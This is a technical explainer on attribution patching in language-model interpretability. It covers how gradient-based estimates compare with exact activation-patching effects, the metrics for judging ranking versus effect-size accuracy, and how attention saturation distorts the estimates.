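# Ranking accuracy and effect-size accuracy in approximate component attribution

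## Activation patching, attribution patching and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. For language models, much of this work is localisation, which means finding the parts of the model that produce a given behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence, and measuring how much each part contributes. Researchers usually do this by changing one part at a time and measuring how much the output changes. The direct form of this experiment is activation patching. A large model has too many parts to test one by one, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the results of all these experiments from a single gradient calculation. The estimates can be right about which parts matter most but wrong about how much they matter, and a claim about the model's mechanism may depend on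 either the ranking or the effect sizes.

### Components, prompts and a metric

The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and blocks of neurons called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position. Both add their results to the residual stream. At the end, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on: an attention head, a neuron, a feature (a direction in the activations that tracks one recognisable property), or an edge (a connection from one part's output to another part's input). A component's activation is its value on a particular prompt.

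*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) provides a working example: "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Jessica", the indirect object, and to predict it a model has to detect in some way that Michael's name has already appeared twice. This sentence is the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley", so no name repeats and nothing in the sentence favours Jessica over Michael.

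Keeping the two prompts close means that swapping an activation between them mainly disturbs the processing of the one detail that differs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the technique, describes a model as a large collection of mechanisms, many of them active on any one input. Some recognise that the text is English, some recognise that a name should come next, and some encode how common each name is. On a well-matched pair, these mechanisms run in much the same way on both prompts, so the swap leaves them mostly undisturbed.

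Finally, patching requires a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Jessica" minus the logit of "Michael". Kramár and colleagues mostly use the negative log-probability of the right answer instead. They note that a logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, which is awkward when several continuations are plausible.

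### The exact effect and what it costs

Activation patching then goes as follows. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations. Run it on the clean prompt, but when the computation reaches component $i$, overwrite its activation $a_i$ with the stored value $a_i'$, and let every later layer recompute from there. Read the metric $M$ and subtract its value on the ordinary clean run:

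$$\Delta_i = M(\text{clean run with } a_i \leftarrow a_i') - M(\text{clean run}).$$

This is the exact effect of component $i$. In a hypothetical example, the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and drops to 1.8 when one head receives its corrupted value, so that head's exact effect is −1.2.

Measuring each component's exact effect takes a separate forward pass through the model, because each patch changes everything downstream of it. The computation required therefore grows with the number of components times the number of prompts. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron separately at each token position, since a neuron may matter at one word and not at another. On a 1,024-token prompt, this gives 2.7 billion neuron components in the language model Chinchilla 70B. A full sweep would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts, and 270 billion for an average over a hundred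 pairs.

Attention heads are far fewer, but patching them individually still takes many forward passes. Nanda considers GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, on a prompt of 100 tokens. It has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, so he estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch by position only the heads that matter.

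### One gradient for every component

The estimate comes from treating the metric as a function of one activation while holding the prompt and the rest of the model fixed. Write $\delta_i = a_i' - a_i$ for the change that the patch makes. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$M(a_i + \delta_i) = M(a_i) + \nabla_{a_i} M \cdot \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H_i\, \delta_i + \dots$$

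where $\nabla_{a_i} M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation and $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Move $M(a_i)$ to the left-hand side and what stands there is the exact effect. Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right and drops the rest:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \nabla_{a_i} M \cdot \delta_i .$$

For a single neuron, the estimated effect is the slope times the change in activation. If the patch lowers the neuron's activation from 2.0 to 0.5, and the metric's slope at the clean value is 0.6 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is −0.9. The exact effect would also be −0.9 if the slope stayed at 0.6 between the two values, which it may not in a real model. Nanda compared estimated and exact effects on GPT-2 Small and found the estimates decent for small components, such as single heads, and bad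 for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

Three passes through the model give every value in the formula for all components. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every $a_i$, and a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every $a_i'$. A backward pass on the clean run gives the gradients. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes them, starts at the metric and applies the chain rule back through the layers, computing the derivative with respect to each activation along the way. The researcher keeps these derivatives rather than the derivatives with respect to the weights, which are used in training. One backward pass is enough because all these derivatives describe the same unaltered clean run, whereas each exact effect requires a different, altered run. Each component's estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum.

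With many prompt pairs, the researcher repeats the three passes for each pair and averages the scores. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values, as do Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, so that a component's positive effects on some pairs and negative effects on others don't cancel out. The averaged score therefore doesn't show whether the component raises or lowers the metric.

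Attribution patching cannot give useful estimates if the metric's gradient is zero at the clean run. Syed and colleagues give the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original. KL divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing is patched, so the clean run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Every estimated effect is therefore zero, even for components whose exact effects are large.

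The same formula scores edges. Patching an edge means that the later component $v$ receives the corrupted output of the earlier component $u$, while every other component still receives the clean one. The estimate multiplies the change in the output of $u$ by the gradient of the metric at the input of $v$:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u \to v} = (a_u' - a_u) \cdot \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} M .$$

Both vectors are in the residual stream, so their product is meaningful for any pair of components that the stream connects. The savings matter most for edges, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues measured exact edge effects only in a small model that completes Python docstrings, because the same sweep took too much compute even in GPT-2 Small. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes attribution patching as replacing one forward pass per edge with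 a small constant number of forward and backward passes. Computing the products for all the pairs still takes some arithmetic, but no further runs of the model.

### From scores to a circuit

A circuit here means a subgraph of the model, a set of components usually taken with the edges between them, that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Calling a subgraph a circuit also implies that the rest of the model hardly matters for that behaviour. Nanda calls his own definition fuzzy and notes that there is no clean line between one large circuit and the many small ones that compose it. A much-studied example is the circuit for the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others carry that information to the end of the sentence, and a last group, the name movers, use it to attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

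The route from estimated effects to such a claim usually has four steps:

1. Score every component or edge with attribution patching over a set of prompt pairs.
2. Sort the scores, normally by absolute value.
3. Cut the list. The cut-off may be a number of components, a minimum score, or a target that the resulting circuit has to reach.
4. Test what is left, typically with a joint intervention: patch everything outside the proposed circuit at once and check how closely the metric matches that of the full model. The closeness of the match is the circuit's faithfulness.

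Edge attribution patching, the method of Syed and colleagues, is a compact version of this. It scores all edges, sorts them by absolute value and keeps the top $k$. For the test they compared the result with circuits that earlier researchers had traced by hand, and they did so for every value of $k$, which spared them the choice of a single cut-off. (They also admit that hand-traced circuits are an imperfect standard.)

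After ranking components by estimated effect, Kramár and colleagues measure the exact effect of each in turn, starting with the largest estimate. This step, which they call verification, removes components whose effects were overestimated. A component ranked far down the list is never measured, unless the researcher continues until the approximation no longer saves any computation. It is now common to combine approximate and exact methods in this way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe using fast approximations for broad localisation and reserving direct interventions for a short list. Some recent work omits the exact measurements altogether. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, because it scores all components simultaneously, which suits large-scale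 analysis.

### What the exact effect depends on

So far, we have judged the estimates against activation patching. That is the right standard for an approximation of activation patching, but a component's exact effect depends on how the patching is done. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the results depend on the corruption, the definition of a component and the metric. They also depend on the direction of patching.

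The choice of corruption determines which components patching can detect. A component with the same activation on both prompts has an exact effect of zero, even if the model needs it, because the patch replaces a value with itself. In the bar example, patching therefore misses components that recognise that the sentence is in English. The corruption also affects how to interpret the metric. In Nanda's main example, the right answer is "John" for one prompt and "Mary" for the other, so the logit difference is negative on one prompt and equally large but positive on the other. A patch that merely wrecked the output and left all logits equal would bring the metric to zero, halfway between these values, and would seem to have recovered half the behaviour.

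Nanda warns against using raw probability as the patching metric. Probability is exponential in the logits, so a patch that recovers half of the difference in log-probability, a substantial result for one component, can appear to have almost no effect. Two researchers who patch the same head on the same prompts but use different metrics could therefore disagree about its importance without either making a measurement error.

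The direction of patching affects which components get large effects. The procedure above, called noising, puts corrupted activations into the clean run to find which components the model needs in order to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to find which components are enough to restore it. Nanda's post mainly uses denoising, so his gradient comes from the corrupted run. Suppose two heads both carry the information that Michael's name has occurred before, and either would suffice. Noising either one has an exact effect near zero, because the other still supplies the information. Denoising either one restores the answer, so both get a large effect. If the model instead needs both heads together, noising either one destroys the behaviour, and denoising only one restores none of it. The direction can also change how good the approximation is. On a set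 of name-completion prompts, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching tracked the exact effects notably worse under denoising than under noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

So an estimate is accurate or inaccurate only with respect to a particular corruption, definition of a component, metric and patching direction. Once a researcher has chosen these, each component has an exact effect, and some estimates will differ from it. How much these errors matter depends on how the researcher uses the estimates, because the steps from a list of scores to a circuit do not all use the same properties of the scores.

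## Ranking accuracy and effect-size accuracy

Ranking components requires only the order of their scores, while claiming that one head accounts for half of the logit difference requires accurate sizes. Choosing ten heads to study requires less than either, because the right ten can be in any order. Researchers have used several measures of agreement between estimated and exact effects, and the same estimates can look excellent by one measure and poor by another. A made-up example with six components shows how far the measures can diverge.

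| Component | Exact effect | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Estimator P doubles every effect. Q is never off by more than 0.03, but it ranks component 5 above component 4. R is exact for five components but gives component 3 a score of 0.02, when its effect is 0.60.

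### Measures of size

The mean absolute error is the average distance between estimated and exact effects over all $n$ components:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{\Delta}_i - \Delta_i| .$$

This measure is 0.505 for P, 0.018 for Q and 0.097 for R. P therefore does much worse than Q and R, although it ranks the components perfectly. R looks tolerable despite ranking a major component last.

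The average also depends on how many unimportant components it includes. If R's six components were joined by 994 others with no effect and no error, its mean absolute error would fall from 0.097 to 0.0006, but its score for component 3 would be as wrong as before. Errors in real models can be just as uneven. In an example on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Taking absolute values also discards the direction of the errors. P's errors all have the same sign and are proportional to the effects, so halving every score would remove them, but the figure of 0.505 doesn't show this.

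Relative error divides the error by a measure of effect size. Papers use different measures, so their relative errors may not be comparable. Dividing each error by that component's own exact effect makes small errors look large when the effect is small. Q's score for component 6 is off by only 0.01, but that is 20% of the component's effect. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the summed absolute errors by the summed absolute effects, which gives 100% for P, 3.6% for Q and 19% for R. Zhang and Wang average the absolute errors of the five components with the largest exact effects, then divide by the range of the exact effects, which gives 63% for P, 2% for Q and 12% for R. For a diagnostic meant to work without exact measurements, they divide by the estimate. R's error on component 3 is 97% of the exact effect but 2,900% of the estimate.

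Sign agreement is the share of components whose estimated and exact effects have the same sign. All three estimators score 100%, including R, because 0.02 is still positive. The measure ignores size, so a component with an exact effect of 0.001 and an estimate of −0.001 counts as a full disagreement. Sign agreement matters when a researcher wants to know whether a head supports the right answer or works against it, but it is meaningless for scores that average absolute values over prompts.

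### Measures of correlation and order

Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how close the points lie to a straight line when each component's exact effect is plotted against its estimate. With $\bar{\Delta}$ and $\bar{\hat{\Delta}}$ for the two means,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{\Delta}_i - \bar{\hat{\Delta}})(\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{\Delta}_i - \bar{\hat{\Delta}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})^2}} .$$

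The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 whenever the estimates, plotted against the exact effects, fall on an upward-sloping line. Multiplying all the estimates by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves $r$ unchanged, so P scores 1.00. Q scores 0.998 and R scores 0.81. A high Pearson correlation is therefore weaker evidence of effect-size accuracy than it may seem, since the estimates could all be double the exact effects, or a tenth of them.

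R-squared is the share of the variance in the exact effects that the fitted line accounts for. For a single line fitted by ordinary least squares it equals $r^2$, which is 0.66 for R, and it ignores scale in the same way. (Some authors compute R-squared against the line on which estimate and exact effect are equal, with nothing fitted. That version does penalise scale: P would score −2.4.)

Both figures are sensitive to extreme values. Suppose Q gave component 1 a score of 5.00 instead of 1.02. The order of its estimates would not change, but $r^2$ would drop from 0.996 to 0.60. A low R-squared can thus come from badly overestimating a few top components, even when the ranking is good.

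Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. Without ties, it is $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a component's two ranks. Kendall correlation looks at pairs. With $C$ pairs in the same order in both lists and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} ,$$

so $(1+\tau)/2$ is the chance that the estimates put a randomly chosen pair in the right order. Q has one pair of the fifteen wrong, which gives $\tau = 0.87$, and R has three wrong, which gives 0.60.

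Rank correlations don't account for scale or for how much a mistake matters. Swapping 0.30 and 0.28 lowers Q's rank correlation as much as swapping 1.00 and 0.80 would have. This matters more in real models, where most components do very little. A model with 384 attention heads has 73,536 pairs of heads, and only about 5% of them include any of the ten most important heads, so the Kendall correlation mostly measures the order of heads that no one would put in a circuit.

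Top-k recall avoids this problem because it depends only on which components are in the top k. At $k=3$, P and Q recover all three components and R recovers two. At $k=4$, Q and R each recover three of four, even though Q misses a component with an effect of 0.30 and includes one of 0.28 instead, while R misses one with an effect of 0.60. Recall does not reflect the size of the missed effect, the order within the top k, or how far down the list a missed component falls.

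| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.505 | 0.018 | 0.097 |
| Summed error / summed effects | 100% | 3.6% | 19% |
| Sign agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.81 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Kendall correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Top-3 recall | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Top-4 recall | 100% | 75% | 75% |

### How small the errors must be to preserve the top k

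Small enough errors in the estimated effects cannot change the order of the components. If a researcher keeps only the top k, the errors that can be tolerated depend on the gap at that cutoff. With components numbered by exact effect, largest first, the gap between the k-th effect and the next one is $g_k = \Delta_k - \Delta_{k+1}$. If every component's error is smaller than half this gap, the top k by estimate are exactly the top k by exact effect.

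To prove it, take any component $i$ inside the exact top k and any component $j$ outside it. Then

$$\hat{\Delta}_i > \Delta_i - \tfrac{g_k}{2} \ge \Delta_k - \tfrac{g_k}{2} = \Delta_{k+1} + \tfrac{g_k}{2} \ge \Delta_j + \tfrac{g_k}{2} > \hat{\Delta}_j .$$

Every component in the true top k therefore scores above every component outside it. If some effects are negative and the researcher sorts by absolute value, the argument still holds for the absolute values, because taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart. The factor of one half cannot be larger, because the k-th and next components tie if the k-th estimate is too low by half the gap and the next is too high by the same amount.

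In the example, the gap at $k=3$ is $0.60 - 0.30 = 0.30$, so any estimator whose errors are all below 0.15 will find the right three components. Q's largest error is 0.03, well below this limit. At $k=4$ the gap is only $0.30 - 0.28 = 0.02$, so the limit falls to 0.01. Q's largest error exceeds that, and Q does select the wrong fourth component.

The condition applies to the largest error, so a small mean error is not enough to satisfy it. R's mean absolute error of 0.097 is below the limit of 0.15 at $k=3$, but R still leaves component 3 out of the top three because all of the error is in one component. A guarantee based on the mean alone would require $n$ times the mean error to be below half the gap, which is unrealistic when $n$ is in the thousands.

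P shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its errors, of up to 1.00, exceed the limit at both cuts, yet it ranks every component correctly. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive constant doesn't change their order, so it is enough for the errors to be small after some such rescaling (for P, by one half). Overestimating or underestimating every effect by the same proportion therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but errors whose proportion varies between components can change it.

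A researcher who has only estimates does not know the exact gaps, but the same proof works with the two lists swapped. If every error is less than half the gap between the k-th estimate and the next, the top k are correct. Checking this requires an upper bound on the largest error, which the gradient calculation does not provide.

### A poor fit alongside good circuit recovery

The puzzle about size and order goes back to Syed and colleagues, who compared edge attribution patching with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an earlier method that works through the model's edges and uses activation patching to decide which to remove. Across all cut-offs, they plotted the share of the hand-traced circuit's edges that each method recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly included. A larger area under this curve means better recovery. Edge attribution patching had the largest area on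 the name-completion task and on a "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year. ACDC with KL divergence as its metric did better on the docstring task. Averaged over the three tasks, the approximation had a larger area than ACDC, even though ACDC uses exact interventions.

The researchers tested whether extremely accurate estimates could explain attribution patching's results by plotting each edge's exact effect against its estimate on the docstring task. The R-squared was 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They concluded that the estimates are not very accurate and that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

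The poor fit and the good recovery do conflict, but less than the two headline results suggest. The R-squared, which measures the fit, comes only from the docstring task, where edge attribution patching did not come first. Exact edge effects were not available for the two tasks it won, so the R-squared there is unknown. The two results also use different standards. R-squared compares the estimates with exact effects, while the recovery curves compare them with a list of edges that human researchers had judged to belong to the circuit. That list does not include effect sizes.

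Recovering such a list mainly requires the edges inside the circuit to have larger scores than the edges outside it, and on the name-completion task the difference was large. The scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, against 0.008 for all the others, and only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. With that much separation, many scores could be wrong by a factor of two without crossing from one group to the other. (These are estimated scores, so they show why the recovery succeeded but not whether the sizes were right.)

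The claim that attribution patching doubles effects is weaker than the R-squared result behind it. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, its slope $b$ depends on the correlation as well as on the scale:

$$b = r\,\frac{s_{\Delta}}{s_{\hat{\Delta}}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s_{\Delta}}{s_{\hat{\Delta}}} = \frac{b}{r} = \frac{0.531}{\sqrt{0.27}} \approx 1.02 ,$$

where $s_{\Delta}$ and $s_{\hat{\Delta}}$ are the standard deviations of the exact effects and the estimates. The two sets of scores have practically the same spread. If the estimates had twice the spread of the exact effects, the slope at this correlation would be about 0.26. A slope of 0.53 is what one would expect from two equally spread sets of numbers that agree only loosely, because a noisy predictor always flattens the fitted line.

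The line can also be fitted in the other direction, predicting the estimates from the exact effects. The slopes of the two regressions multiply to $r^2$, so this slope would be $0.27/0.531 \approx 0.51$. By the same reasoning, that would mean attribution patching makes effects look half as large as they are. This contradicts the conclusion from the first regression, and the data support neither conclusion as a general rule.

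Attribution patching still overestimates some edges. When Syed and colleagues moved the activations of several outlying edges gradually from the clean to the corrupted value, the initial slope overshot the final effect. Across all edges, however, the errors in their data look less like those of P, which a single rescaling would fix, and more like scatter that differs from edge to edge. By the gap condition, such scatter can damage a ranking.

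### Ranking evidence without magnitude evidence

Kramár and colleagues ran the most thorough test of attribution patching against exact effects, but they evaluated only the relative rank of the estimates, not how closely the estimated sizes match the exact ones. They wanted to identify important components, and effect size mattered to them only as a means to that end. They assumed that a researcher who needed sizes would verify the highest-ranked components one at a time. They also did not measure how common false positives are.

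Their main measure follows from this workflow. They count the forward passes needed to find and verify all of the K components with the largest exact effects. This includes the passes used to compute the estimates, plus one exact measurement for each component down the estimated ranking until all K have been found. They compare this total with that of an oracle that already has the exact order and so needs only K measurements. In the six-component example, P and Q need three measurements to find the top three, while R needs all six because component 3 is at the bottom of its ranking. For the top four, P needs four measurements, Q five and R six. Unlike top-k recall, this measure depends on how far down the ranking a missed component has fallen.

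It also shows why ranking can be enough. Verification replaces each estimate with the exact effect, so P's score being double the true value no longer matters, and overestimating a component wastes only one measurement.

When Kramár and colleagues average over many prompts, they define the exact and estimated scores differently. For the exact score, they average the signed effects and then take the absolute value, but for the estimated score, they take absolute values first. If a component raises the metric by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, its exact score is 0, but its estimated score is 0.5 even if the estimate for every prompt is perfect. This choice is sensible for a search, where overestimating a component is safer than overlooking it. As a measure of effect size, though, the estimated score would have a large error that no improvement to the gradient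 could remove.

They do allow that researchers who aren't concerned about false positives might sometimes skip verification. The published scores would then be the raw estimates. The study's evidence supports reading these as a rough order of importance, but it doesn't support reading a score of 0.6 as twice the effect of a score of 0.3.

### More recent comparisons

Zhang and Wang report both ranking accuracy and effect-size accuracy for attention heads in several language models. The name-completion and greater-than tasks are described above, and in the factual task the model completes a statement of fact. Their ranking measures include Kendall correlation and NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain). NDCG@10 is a score for the top ten, where errors nearer the top of the list lower the score more and a perfect result is 1.

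| Model and task | Kendall correlation | NDCG@10 | Top-5 relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 0.35 | 0.94 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 0.41 | 0.93 | 20% |
| GPT-2 Small, name completion | 0.57 | 1.00 | 18% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 0.58 | 1.00 | 36% |
| Gemma-2-2B, name completion | 0.65 | 1.00 | 17% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 0.69 | 0.94 | 44% |
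| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 0.72 | 0.79 | 52% |

They describe the overall ranking as already strong, which seems generous for the bottom of the range. A Kendall correlation of 0.35 means that the estimates put about two-thirds of pairs in the right order, compared with half for guessing. At 0.72, they put 86% of pairs in the right order.

Researchers cannot infer top-k recall or effect-size accuracy from a rank correlation over all heads. The published NDCG values match a version of the score that gives equal credit to every head in the exact top ten and none to the rest. If this is the version used, 0.94 means nine of the ten heads were recovered and 0.79 means seven were. Pythia-410M has the worst Kendall correlation in the table on the name-completion task, yet recovers nine of its top ten heads and all of its top five. Gemma-2-2B has the best Kendall correlation on the factual task, but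 recovers the fewest of its top ten heads and has the highest top-5 relative error. The seven cases are enough to show that the inference is unreliable, but too few to establish a trend.

Averaging over prompts makes these rankings more accurate. Zhang and Wang rank the heads by their absolute scores averaged over all the prompts. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, the five heads with the largest averaged estimates are the correct five. They also report that attribution patching recovers 70.1% of the top five heads across 200 prompts of that task. A single list of five can only give a multiple of 20%, so this figure must be an average over prompts, and on a typical prompt one or two of the five heads are wrong. The choice of prompts also matters. In a separate analysis of 50 name-completion prompts in the same model, the head with the seventh-largest exact effect ranked 27th by estimate.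 This could not happen in a ranking with an NDCG@10 of 1.00. That head is a real counterpart of R's component 3.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), a study of attention heads in several models, found the pattern of Q in a check on a much larger model.

The estimates for Llama-3.1-70B agreed well with exact single-head patching on the size of the effects and on which heads had large effects. The rank correlation over all heads was lower, and according to the study, the complete rankings are not interchangeable. The study used the estimates only to select high-effect heads, which the agreement supports, and does not extend the result to the other models.

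The clearest example of how far accuracy can vary between models comes from work on robots. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. They corrupted the instructions in several ways, such as by replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions like "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the attention block's output in each layer of the part that generates actions, and compared estimated with exact effects on a subset of layers. The metric was the error in the predicted movement.

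| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The estimates track the exact effects closely in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 they are nearly useless for both ranking the effects and estimating their size, and neither correlation differs significantly from zero. The method, robot tasks and kinds of corruption were the same for both models, so a successful check on one model is only weak evidence that the method will work on another.

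Prompts with reversed directions caused some of the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, at most 0.0013, while the exact effects were strongly negative. When Wulff and Cangelosi repeated the comparison without these prompts, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251, while the Pearson correlation hardly changed. They interpret this as better agreement on order but continued failure on magnitude. This is plausible because estimates that fall short by different amounts in different layers can keep some of the correct order without lying near a line when plotted against the exact effects.

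The evidence for even this partial recovery is weak. The Spearman correlation of 0.251 has a p-value of 0.067, and the reported p-values imply only about 54 data points. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.5, which includes the original 0.097. The data points are also not independent, because the same layers recur under each type of corruption.

The Pearson correlation of 0.946 on GR00T shows that attribution patching's estimates are nearly proportional to the exact effects, up to a constant shift. Wulff and Cangelosi take it to mean that the estimates closely approximate the magnitude of the exact effects, but P would have scored even higher. Confirming the magnitudes would require the slope and intercept of the fitted line, or the mean absolute error.

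## How a linear estimate distorts the size and order of effects

Attribution patching tracked the exact effects closely in one of the robot models and hardly at all in the other, although the formula was the same. The formula uses the slope of the metric at a single point, the unpatched run, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the slope changes as the component's activation moves to its patched value.

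### The terms that the estimate leaves out

The error of an estimate is the exact effect minus the estimated one, which is everything in the Taylor expansion after the gradient term. Zhang and Wang split it into two parts:

$$\Delta_i - \hat{\Delta}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H_i\, \delta_i + \Phi_i .$$

Here $\delta_i$ is again the change in activation, and $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. The product $\delta_i^{\top} H_i \delta_i$ is the curvature of the metric in the direction of the patch, which measures how fast the slope is changing at the start of the move. The cubic remainder $\Phi_i$ accounts for changes in the curvature along the way. Its size is at most $L_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^3/6$, where $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ is the length of the change and $L_i$ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes between the clean and patched values.

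In the earlier example, the neuron's activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the metric's initial slope is 0.6, so the estimated effect is −0.9. If the second derivative is 0.2 throughout, the remainder is zero, the quadratic term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 1.5^2 = 0.225$, and the exact effect is −0.675. Averaging the slope gives the same result. The slope falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and its average, 0.45, times the change of −1.5 is −0.675. Attribution patching overestimates the size of the effect here because it uses the initial slope instead of the average.

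Halving the change in activation halves the estimate, but it divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. Smaller patches therefore tend to have smaller relative errors.

The limit on the remainder is hard to use as a guarantee because nobody knows $L_i$ in advance. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_i$ by probing the Hessian at three points along each path, which can only underestimate it. The resulting limit held for 82% of the head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, but a guarantee about the top k needs a limit that holds for every component.

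### When a wrong size becomes a wrong order or sign

If $q_i$ is the error divided by the estimate, then $\Delta_i = (1+q_i)\,\hat{\Delta}_i$. For estimator P, $q_i$ was −0.5 for every component, so the order did not change. If $q_i$ varies between components, the order can change, and if $q_i$ falls below −1, the estimate has the wrong sign. In the neuron example, the sign is wrong once the second derivative exceeds 0.8. When the second derivative is 1.0, the quadratic term is 1.125 and the exact effect is +0.225, but the estimate is −0.9.

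These relations also show how much error a ranking can absorb. If no relative error exceeds $r$, with $r$ below 1, all the signs are right, and any two estimates whose sizes differ by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

are in the right order. For errors of up to 10% the factor is 1.22, for 30% it is 1.86, and for 50% it is 3. A head with an estimate four times as large as another's is safely ahead even if both estimates are off by half.

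Nothing in a transformer makes $q_i$ equal across components, because each has its own change in activation and its own Hessian. Curvature can therefore damage a ranking as well as the sizes. (It can do so even when it is slight, if a component's direct and indirect effects almost cancel.)

### Saturated attention

The clearest case of a misleading slope occurs inside attention heads. A head scores a pair of token positions by multiplying one position's query vector by the other's key vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information the head takes from each position. Attention is saturated when one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Small changes in the scores then hardly affect the weights.

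With only two keys, the weight on the first depends on the gap $g$ between the two scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \text{with slope } p(1-p).$$

Suppose a head attends almost entirely to one name in the clean prompt, with a gap of 6, and evenly to two names in the corrupted prompt, with a gap of 0.

| Change in gap | Slope at the start | Estimated change in weight | Exact change in weight |
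|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 0.0025 | −0.015 | −0.498 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.25 | +1.5 | +0.498 |

The linear estimate of this head's effect is far too small or far too large, depending on the direction of patching. Noising the head's query moves the gap from 6 to 0, and the estimate is about 34 times too small. Denoising it moves the gap from 0 to 6, and the estimate is three times too large. The denoising estimate is also impossible, since a weight that starts at 0.5 can rise by at most 0.5.

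Saturation changes the order because it affects some heads and not others. If a second head's gap goes from 1 to 0, its weight falls by 0.231, and the estimate of 0.197 is fairly accurate. If the metric depends equally and linearly on both heads' weights, the saturated head has more than twice the effect of the second one, but its estimate is 13 times smaller.

With two keys, the linear estimate gets the sign right because the weight on the first key always rises with the gap between the scores. With three or more keys, a patched query shifts all the scores at once, and the weight on one position can rise at first and then fall below its starting value as another position gains weight. The initial slope then has the wrong sign.

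Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation in Pythia-12B when they prompted it for the country Barcelona is in. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching many of these greatly changed the attention weights.

### The query-key fix

Their remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and use a linear estimate only for what comes after it. For a query, the procedure is:

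1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the queries. Run it on the clean prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that the patch would really produce.
3. Subtract the clean weights.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights, and add up the products.

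In symbols, with $w$ for the vector of attention weights,

$$\hat{\Delta}^{\text{query}} = (w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{w} M .$$

In the two-key example, step 3 gives the exact change of −0.498 in place of −0.015.

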